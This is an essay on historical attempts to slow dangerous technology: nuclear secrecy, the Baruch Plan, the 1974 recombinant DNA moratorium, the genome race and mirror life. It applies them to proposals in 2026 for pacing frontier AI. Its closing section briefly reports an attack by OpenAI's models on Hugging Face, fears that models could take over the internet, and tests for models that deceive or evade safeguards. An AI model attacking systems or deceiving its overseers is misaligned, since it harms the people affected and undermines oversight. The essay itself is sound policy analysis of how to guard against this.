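The pact of 1939 and the censorship of 1940 were attempts to slow a rival, and they don't show that the physicists wanted to develop nuclear energy slowly. In this respect they resemble today's export controls on chips more than they resemble Hassabis's ideal. Szilard spent the same months trying to speed up American research, and complained that nobody in the country did any experiments on chain reactions in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the following spring.

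### Did secrecy slow Germany?

The best argument that secrecy made a difference concerns graphite. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. Germany turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's graphite measurement might have changed the course of the war, because the Germans would have known that graphite could work.

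Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give a different explanation. Physicists measure a material's tendency to capture neutrons in millibarns, and a lower number is better for a reactor. Using modern data, Park and colleagues put Bothe's graphite at 7.7 millibarns and the best American graphite of 1942 at 4.1. Pure carbon is about 3.2. Most of the difference came from traces of boron. American graphite was purer because manufacturers had found exceptionally clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, while Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Bothe made a mistake in his calculations, but he was right that the graphite he could get was impractical.

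The German army eventually learned about the boron, but wrote in its February 1942 review that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. Germany also badly needed its coke for steel. Knowing Fermi's secret measurement wouldn't have solved either problem. His result was also partly luck, because he got 3.0 millibarns, close to the right value for pure carbon, from commercial graphite that should have given a considerably higher one.

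This weakens the case for secrecy without refuting it. Park and colleagues show that graphite was a bad choice for Germany in 1942. But if German physicists had known two years earlier that pure carbon would work, they might have looked harder for a clean source while their army was still interested. Bothe would at least have had a reason to suspect his sample. Secrecy probably mattered less for plutonium, since the Berkeley letter was in print and the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested a similar route to a bomb in July 1940.

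Katja Grace, who later wrote the essay on slowing down AI, studied Szilard's campaign for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report* (2015), his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. That seems about right. Secrecy also unintentionally alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

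### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

Szilard drafted the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that a nuclear bomb might be possible. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the letter had little effect on when the United States built one. The turning point came in 1941, when British scientists persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, that a bomb might not be very hard for the United States to make. By late 1942 the government had decided to produce bombs, and the army took over the project. Bush expected to spend $400 million and to have bombs around the beginning of 1945. The project cost $2 billion, and the first bomb test came in July 1945.

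Many of the scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. But the German army had reviewed its uranium work in February 1942, decided that it would not be decisive in the war, and handed it to the civilian Ministry of Education. The Americans began their production programme months later, not knowing that Germany had stopped seriously trying to build a bomb for that war. OpenAI misjudged Anthropic in a similar way before it released ChatGPT.

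The Allies found out gradually:

| Date | What they learned |
|---|---|
| Early 1944 | British intelligence concluded that Germany was not doing large-scale work on a bomb |
| November 1944 | An American mission called Alsos found Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb |
| April 1945 | Alsos captured a small, unfinished reactor in southern Germany and several leading scientists |
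| 8 May 1945 | Germany surrendered |

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, asked to go home because he heard in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their own bomb project. He sailed for Britain that December. He recalled in 1985 that most of the colleagues he had talked to were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some were afraid that leaving would harm their careers. Rotblat also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

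Secrecy made it harder for others to follow him. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago wrote that they had lived "in constant apprehension" of a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe. Apparently nobody had told them what Alsos had found in Strasbourg six months earlier.

The Manhattan Project is therefore fairly good evidence that a large programme can continue after its original reason has gone. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to finish, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, so inertia was not the only cause. But a laboratory set up to beat one rival can easily find another, as OpenAI did after Google.

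### The Franck Report

The Chicago scientists, including Szilard, served on a committee under the physicist James Franck. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), finished on 11 June 1945, argued against dropping the bomb on a Japanese city without warning. The committee said that fear of Germany had been the main reason for building the bomb so quickly, and that its first use should depend on what would happen after the war.

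Franck and colleagues expected America's lead to be temporary, because the basic science was common knowledge and the Soviet Union probably had uranium somewhere in its enormous territory. They estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the head start and eight to ten to draw level. They argued that having more bombs would not make the United States safe, since a weaker enemy might be tempted to strike first. They concluded that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries doubt American promises. They proposed instead to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations.

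The Franck Report also argued that the United States should delay using the bomb even if no agreement was possible, because using it would show every other government that it worked. Until then, rivals would have to join the race "on the basis of guesswork". Similarly, ChatGPT's success later showed OpenAI's competitors that the technology worked.

Even the scientists most worried about an arms race wanted the United States to keep its lead. The committee did not ask the government to stop making bombs, and its pessimistic argument assumed that the country would use the delay to build up a substantial stockpile over five or six years.

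The report came too late to have much influence. On 1 June the government's Interim Committee had already concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). A panel of scientific advisers, which included Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, also disagreed with Franck. The panel thought that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. A military censor later inked out some of the report's sentences and changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, almost exactly when Franck and his colleagues had said a rival might.

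### An authority that would own the dangerous work

International control became official American policy within months. Bush told President Truman in September 1945 that the choice was between a secret arms race and international collaboration. He thought sharing scientific knowledge with the Soviet Union would give little away, because the real secrets were in the construction of the bombs and the manufacturing processes. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them.

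In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues unanimously rejected the obvious plan of banning bombs and sending inspectors to check. A country making fuel for power stations does most of the same work as a country making bombs, so an inspector would have to judge its intentions. They cited an estimate that one uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. Good scientists wouldn't want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research wouldn't recognise a new method. Above all, a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

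They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines and run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It alone would research nuclear explosives, so that nobody else would know more about them. (Seven years later, CERN's founders kept their laboratory out of military work.) Countries and companies could still do most other research, make radioactive materials for medicine and run the safer kinds of power reactor under licence.

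Inspection would then be much simpler, because any uranium mine the Authority did not own would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The proposal for MAGIC, the exclusive AI consortium, applies the same reasoning to large training runs. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no government would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

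The consultants relied on two facts about nuclear weapons that have no close equivalent in AI. The first was that nobody can start a chain reaction without uranium. Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability. The second was that other countries would have time to respond if a country diverted the fuel from one of the safer power reactors. The consultants estimated that the country might need two or three years to make a few bombs. Other countries would not have that time if someone stole an AI model.

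The plan was vaguer about what the United States would give up. The United States would disclose its knowledge in stages, ending with how to build the bomb. It would have to stop making bombs at some point, but Acheson's committee emphasised that the plan set no date. The consultants also required that a country such as the United States still be relatively secure compared with any other if the system collapsed, a natural condition for Americans to set but one that gave the Soviet Union good reason to be suspicious.

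### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Presenting it on 14 June 1946, Baruch said, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He kept the Authority but would let it manage some dangerous activities without owning them. His main addition was swift and certain punishment for violators, and he wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their right to veto it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had meant to rely on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate penalties.

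Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first sign a treaty banning nuclear weapons and destroy the ones they had, then discuss how to enforce the ban.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch's plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the dangerous work | The Authority | The Authority | National governments |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a later stage, with no date | Once controls and penalties are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
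| What happens to violators | Other countries get a warning and decide what to do | Fixed penalties, with no veto | National laws punish them, and the veto stays |

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The United States also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the negotiations, which probably made its offer look less sincere.

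Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of 1946, and on 30 December the commission approved his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still had to go through the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The talks dragged on until the Soviet test in 1949. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, as the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts.

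Baruch's demand about the veto offended the Soviet Union and would have achieved little, since punishing a great power for building nuclear weapons would probably have meant war, whatever the voting rules. But the consultants' original plan might well have failed even without it. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, and spies had already given him much of what the Americans were offering to disclose. The first Soviet reactor, which used graphite, started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote.

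The deeper difficulty was America's lead. A treaty that bound both countries equally would have preserved it, because American engineers would still have known how to build bombs after the United States destroyed its own, while Soviet engineers would have had to stop before they learned. Bohr foresaw this problem, and in 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before a bomb existed. They refused. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have accepted, but an American offer would probably have been more attractive before Hiroshima than after it. A government that wants to pool frontier AI faces the same timing problem, because the leader has little reason to share while its lead is large, which is when it has the most to offer.

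In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, formally proposed handing the technology to an international body, though on conditions the Soviet Union would not accept. This counts against one common objection to a CERN for AI, that no government would even consider giving up so much control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that such radical schemes can get broad support, and Wellerstein says that even many in the American military accepted the idea until relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

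Governments eventually settled for a more modest system, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency has, since 1957, inspected nuclear plants that belong to individual countries. Lilienthal's consultants had thought an arrangement much like this hopeless. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, so the consultants were probably too pessimistic about inspection. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which most of those inspections serve, allowed the five countries that had already tested bombs to keep them.

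## Recombinant DNA and the human genome

In 1939, Szilard failed to persuade a French laboratory to withhold its results. In July 1974, however, eleven American biologists asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did. By 1977, some of the same scientists were competing to make human insulin, and one laboratory had broken the safety rules.

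### The moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists in California learned to cut DNA with an enzyme that leaves sticky ends, so pieces from any two sources can join. They could then put a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide, and the bacteria would copy the gene too.

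The worry about recombinant DNA began with a plan by Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). When she mentioned this at a summer course in 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter. By June 1972 Mertz had made the hybrid DNA she needed, but she sterilised it instead of putting it into bacteria.

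Berg's group fell behind its rivals because of its caution. In 1973, Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) were the first to clone recombinant DNA in bacteria, using a method that Mertz had helped to discover. That autumn they cloned frog DNA with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, who did not tell Berg until the experiment was over. Cohen and Boyer, but not Mertz or Morrow, became the legal inventors of the technique. Berg's decision still prevented the experiment that Pollack feared, at least for a while, because the rivals had used less worrying DNA.

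The frog experiment suggested that bacteria could copy almost any gene. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other self-replicating DNA. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

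That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists. Its organisers kept human genetic engineering and military uses off the agenda to concentrate on laboratory safety. The participants replaced most of the moratorium with a sliding scale, in which riskier experiments needed stronger physical barriers and weaker bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The NIH published similar guidelines in the summer of 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1, an ordinary room, to P4, which had airlocks and sealed cabinets. Scientists could use a new plasmid only after the NIH had certified it.

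### Why the biologists complied

Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed". It covered only two kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months, with a meeting already planned to review it. The signatories included Boyer and Cohen, who were among those best able to do the suspended experiments, so nobody had to fear that they would use the pause to get further ahead.

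The scientists were also protecting themselves. After an earlier safety meeting in 1973, Berg had his staff's blood tested, and everyone had antibodies to the monkey virus, although nobody was ill. But at that meeting, Francis Black of Yale said that the lives cancer research would save might justify even five or ten deaths.

A university laboratory that ignored the later guidelines could lose its NIH grants, and biologists knew that Congress might pass stricter laws if they failed to regulate themselves. The guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, as critics pointed out at the time.

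There were also no products to sell yet. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* says there had "as yet been no practical application of the new techniques". But Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium that both inventors had signed. The university argued that it could use the patent to make companies follow the safety rules. Berg worried that news of the application might derail the discussions at Asilomar. While there, Cohen refused to discuss it with a colleague who considered himself a co-inventor.

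### The race for human insulin

Diabetics then injected insulin from pigs and cattle. Supplies were limited, and Time's *With a little help from E. coli* put the share of patients with allergic reactions at about 5 per cent. Bacteria carrying the human gene might produce as much human insulin as anyone needed. Eli Lilly, the main American producer, signed contracts with three competing teams: Walter Gilbert's at Harvard; one at UCSF, in the laboratories of Howard Goodman and William Rutter; and Genentech, which Boyer had founded in April 1976 with a young venture capitalist, Robert Swanson. Genentech had twelve employees when it joined the race.

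The breach happened at UCSF, where Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, wanted to clone the rat insulin gene as a step towards the human one. On 16 January 1977 he started using a plasmid from Boyer's laboratory called pBR322. He thought the NIH had cleared it, but the NIH had only approved it, not yet certified it. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept studying the clones until early March, and later destroyed them.

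Ullrich then repeated the work with an older plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April. UCSF announced its success at a press conference on 23 May and did not mention the first attempt. Rumours spread, and other scientists noticed how fast the team had been. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that a group at Harvard was taking much longer over similar experiments. Some people suspected that the published paper described work with the uncertified plasmid, because the team had finished only three weeks after the NIH certified the plasmid named in the paper.

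The NIH certified pBR322 itself as safe that July, about six months after Ullrich used it. His original mistake was not very alarming, but it was worse that the laboratory carried on for a month after finding out. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Harvard had more trouble with the rules because it was in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city, whose mayor talked of "Frankensteins" in the laboratories, halted the riskier experiments for several months in 1976. Cloning the human insulin gene also required a P4 laboratory, and Gilbert's team had to use one in Britain, at the government research centre at Porton Down. There the team found that it had cloned rat insulin again, because rat DNA had contaminated its samples.

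Boyer avoided all this by using a synthetic gene. The NIH restricted work with animal DNA because it feared the DNA might contain unknown viruses. Chemists assemble a synthetic gene letter by letter, so it contains nothing unknown, and the restrictions did not apply. In February 1977 Boyer arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to make an insulin gene this way. They first tested the approach on a smaller hormone, somatostatin, and announced their success in December. Insulin consists of two chains, so they built a gene for each. Genentech announced in September 1978 that bacteria had made human insulin, and by 1982 Lilly was ready to produce it.

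Riggs recalled that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan". Yi argues that without Asilomar another team might have won. This counts in favour of the guidelines, because they pushed the most commercial competitor towards a safer and quicker method. Less encouragingly, they put the greatest burden on scientists who obeyed them.

According to the National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995), the university groups and Genentech had different goals, which explains much of the company's commercial success. "Race" may therefore be slightly the wrong word for all three teams. Harvard was interested in natural genes for their own sake, and its researchers went on to use the insulin gene to study how mammals evolved, for which a synthetic gene would have been of little use.

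### What broke and what held

The moratorium held, and the system that replaced it mostly held too. Harvard moved its experiment across the Atlantic although it could have done the work quietly at home, and UCSF gave up working clones. But a team that expected a prize broke a rule, and the public learned of it only because of rumours. Outsiders could hardly have told an honest mistake from deliberate cheating.

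Nobody is known to have fallen ill from the kind of organism that the 1974 letter described. The NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978, partly because biologists had discovered that animal genes contain extra stretches that bacteria cannot process, so most natural animal genes would not work in bacteria. Laboratories have since done a huge number of these experiments without causing an epidemic. The danger was therefore probably small from the start, and the good safety record is weak evidence of how well the rules would have contained a dangerous organism. Berg could not have known this in 1974, and waiting seven months to find out more did little to set back research.

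### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project was much more like CERN. The US government launched it in October 1990 with a plan to read all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005, at a cost of about $3 billion. Laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China took part. In 1996 the participants agreed to publish new stretches of sequence within 24 hours, free for anyone to use.

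The Human Genome Project was slow because its leaders wanted an accurate result. Machines could read only a few hundred letters at a time, so scientists first divided the genome into overlapping segments of about 150,000 letters and worked out their order. They broke each segment into small fragments, read each fragment several times, fitted the fragments together by computer and closed the gaps. The project spent much of its early years on maps, cheaper methods and simpler organisms such as yeast. By the spring of 1998, about halfway through, it had finished only a few per cent of the human sequence.

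That May the biologist Craig Venter and Perkin-Elmer, whose sequencing machines many laboratories used, announced that they would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million. Their new company, Celera, would skip the map, break the whole genome into fragments at once, read them and use computers to put them in order. Critics expected mistakes because human DNA contains many long passages that are nearly identical. Celera planned to make money by selling access to its database and patenting some genes.

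The public project responded within days. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, roughly doubled its funding for the Sanger Centre near Cambridge so that it could sequence a third of the genome. In October 1998 the American leaders brought the completion date forward from 2005 to 2003 and promised a "working draft" by 2001. Five months later they brought the draft forward to the spring of 2000. They kept using their map of the genome but stopped perfecting each segment before going on to the next, and concentrated the work in five large centres. Celera's sister company made money from both sides, since it sold the public centres many of their new machines.

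On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced a joint success at the White House with Venter and Francis Collins, who led the American part of the public project. Neither project had finished. The public draft had about 150,000 gaps. Celera had read the genome about five times over instead of the ten it had planned, and made up the difference with the public project's data. Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, three leaders of the public effort, later argued that Celera's result therefore did not prove that its method worked on its own, but Celera's scientists disagreed.

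The public project completed its sequence in April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan, with fewer than 400 gaps. Other scientists did not finish the last 8 per cent or so, mostly repetitive DNA, until 2022.

### What the haste cost and gained

The public project and Celera both paid to sequence much of the same DNA, and for almost three years researchers had to work with a patchy draft. Celera also restricted the use of its data. The economist Heidi Williams found that the genes covered by these restrictions attracted 20 to 30 per cent less later research and product development, even though the restrictions lasted two years at most. But scientists had a usable version of most human genes well before 2005. Because the public project gave its results away, its faster pace also reduced the number of genes that Celera could charge for.

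Celera, with a tenth of the money, had made a public, international project abandon its schedule within five months. Steady funding did not protect the project from competition, because its leaders were strongly opposed to letting a private company control the human genome. In the terms of the race models, their enmity was high. They could have let Celera finish first and corrected its work later, but scientists might have had to pay for the data in the meantime.

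Abandoning the slow plan caused no disaster, but it also carried little risk of one. The plan protected the quality of the sequence, and scientists could fix gaps and errors later. Nobody thought an early draft could kill people. The case shows how easily competition can override a slow programme, but not that it would be safe to do the same with something dangerous. The social consequences were potentially more serious, since employers or insurers might use genetic information against people. The project paid for research on such questions from the beginning, but Congress did not pass a general law against genetic discrimination until 2008, five years after the sequence was complete.

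### Mirror life

Biologists have found it easier to be cautious about mirror life, which no laboratory has created. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things overwhelmingly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with every such molecule reversed. It could feed on nutrients that are identical to their mirror images, and it might grow normally while immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria failed to recognise it.

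Scientists had pointed out the danger of mirror cells in 1992, but public funders still treated building them as an interesting challenge. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that wanted to build them, and that Chinese and European funders supported related work. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 co-authors warned against creating mirror bacteria. Some of them had previously worked towards doing so.

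The warning changed what funders would pay for. In 2025 several American funders said they would not support work aimed at mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Britain's main research funder did no more than add the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium immediately.

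More governments and organisations took up mirror life in 2026. An American foundation and a Chinese arms-control association jointly stated that mirror organisms "should never be created", according to the biosecurity newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026). That summer the White House barred federal funding for mirror-life research as part of a wider policy on dangerous pathogens. Huxiu's Chinese report on the policy, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), says that violators can lose their federal money and the right to apply for new life-science grants for five years. It adds that no government has outlawed the research, and that scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense yet. Even some supporters of stricter pathogen regulation thought the policy's wording was too vague.

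The main disagreement is about how close research should come to creating a mirror organism. Mirror-image proteins might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers consider the risks of such molecules low. A mirror ribosome, the mirror-image version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins, would make these drugs easier to produce, but it would also remove a large obstacle to making a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody built one, but he could accept one that was never put into a cell.

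The danger itself is also somewhat uncertain. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. It is less certain that our immune systems would fail to detect them. Fady wants researchers to test this with mirror molecules, because such tests would not bring anyone much closer to making a living mirror organism.

Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, says that no group is known to be working on mirror organisms, so the restraint seems to be holding. But Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts their possible creation ten to thirty years away, and they have few obvious uses, so the restraint has hardly been tested. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage. Mirror life could still become more valuable. Gene splicing had no practical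 application at the time of Asilomar, but Boyer had a gene-splicing company a little over a year later.

### Comparing the historical cases

The most useful comparison is between the moratorium and the insulin race, because they involved the same country, the same technique and many of the same people. Fewer teams were competing for insulin than could have broken the moratorium, so the number of rivals does not explain why the breach came later. By then the potential rewards had grown and scientists had become less afraid of the experiments, though it is hard to say which mattered more.

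Funders had a lot of power over university biologists, but they did not always use it to encourage caution. The NIH made Harvard and UCSF more careful, while the genome project's funders told their laboratories to hurry. Agreement about a danger was not enough to produce restraint either. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both understood what atomic bombs could do, but each still wanted the other to give way first.

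Seven cases are too few to separate these influences properly, and the last one has not finished.

| Case | Size of the prize | Rivals | Visibility of cheating | Funders' leverage | Agreement on the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's secrecy pact, 1939 | Scientific credit and research money | A few groups in several countries | High, but only once the secret was in print | Little | Weak | Failed within weeks |
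| American censorship of fission papers, 1940 | Credit, which authors could claim later | Laboratories in one country | High, since editors sent papers to a committee | Little, but journals could refuse to publish | Strong once France was falling | Held |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Military power | Two main ones | Low without inspectors | None over the two governments | Strong on the bomb, weak on who should disarm first | Failed |
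| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Mostly credit, with a patent pending | A small field of laboratories | Fairly high, since scientists wanted to publish | High | Fairly strong | Held for seven months |
| Insulin race, 1976–78 | A valuable drug | Three main teams | Moderate, through rumours and suspicious speed | High over universities, low over companies | Weakening | One known breach, no known harm |
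| Human genome, 1998–2000 | Control of genetic data, and prestige | Two | Irrelevant, since nobody had promised to go slowly | High, but used for speed | Nobody thought the sequence itself dangerous | Slow schedule abandoned |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Small so far | None known | Uncertain | High over public laboratories | Strong on organisms, weaker on earlier steps | Holding, but barely tested |

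## Whether rival developers can agree to slow down

The biologists who postponed their experiments in 1974 had nothing to sell, whereas the heads of the leading American AI companies were competing for customers when they said in 2026 that they wanted to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were also both planning to sell shares to the public. By early December the companies' heads had agreed that somebody should control the pace of AI, but not on how much to slow down or who would enforce it.

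### From Davos to September

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would support a pause if every competitor paused too. This committed them to little, because nobody was offering to pause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had promised to stop training more powerful models if the company's precautions fell behind, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to stop alone. It now wanted its rivals to hold back as well, arguing that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

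In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve too fast for anyone to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Their reason was that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of development across the whole frontier. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

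Some signatories described the race much as the game theorists do. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help create common knowledge. Common knowledge, in which everyone knows that the others are worried and knows that the others know it too, is useful if the race is a trust game.

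Hassabis published a more detailed proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the same month, while still running Google DeepMind. It calls for the United States to create a standards body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Eventually they would write tests that developers had never seen, so nobody could train a model to pass them.

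This is very different from the "CERN-like effort" that Hassabis described to Abram in April. The companies would stay separate and keep competing, and 30 days is far less than an extra decade or two. A review just before release would also come too late to prevent accidents during internal testing. He comes closest to his old ideal in a single clause, where he says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary". He doesn't explain who would decide this or what would happen to a laboratory that refused.

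On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying the slowdown was already necessary. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of models could take over the entire internet.

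Amodei also said he had not wanted a slowdown earlier because he thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. Researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that the models are worth studying, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, extra years in the laboratory before ChatGPT would have done little for safety unless researchers had used them to build stronger models.

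Amodei's rivals replied quickly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. and that an hour later Elon Musk, who now runs his own AI company, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30, and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct, though "the details need working through". Parekh's newsletter on the proposals reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, dissented.

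The developers had their own reasons to agree. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, congressional elections were seven weeks away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly promising restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

### Amodei's plan

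Under Amodei's plan, developers would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

The outsiders would be embedded evaluators from independent teams such as METR, and each frontier company would give them the kind of access its own employees have. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them, and would report incidents. The arrangement is based on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

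Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve. Amodei thinks they would need help from their governments, partly because some of this coordination may otherwise be illegal.

Amodei also wants the United States to seek agreements with China, which he ranks by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement that both countries must test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei thinks a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by slowing down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and he compares the idea to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison is weak on verification, because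 inspectors can count large objects like missiles, but there is no agreed way to measure how fast an AI company is improving.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for an American law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, goes through its five principles:

| Principle | What the law would require | Likely effect on pace |
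|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Small |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block a release or internal training | Large when a model fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff with employee-like access | None directly, but they could check the other rules |
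| Speed limit | A wait before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one | Direct, depending on the length of the wait |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety | Potentially the largest |

This is much stronger than a review 30 days before release, because it covers models that no customer has seen. The last principle is a stage gate like the one in the MAGIC proposal, except that several competing companies would each have to pass it.

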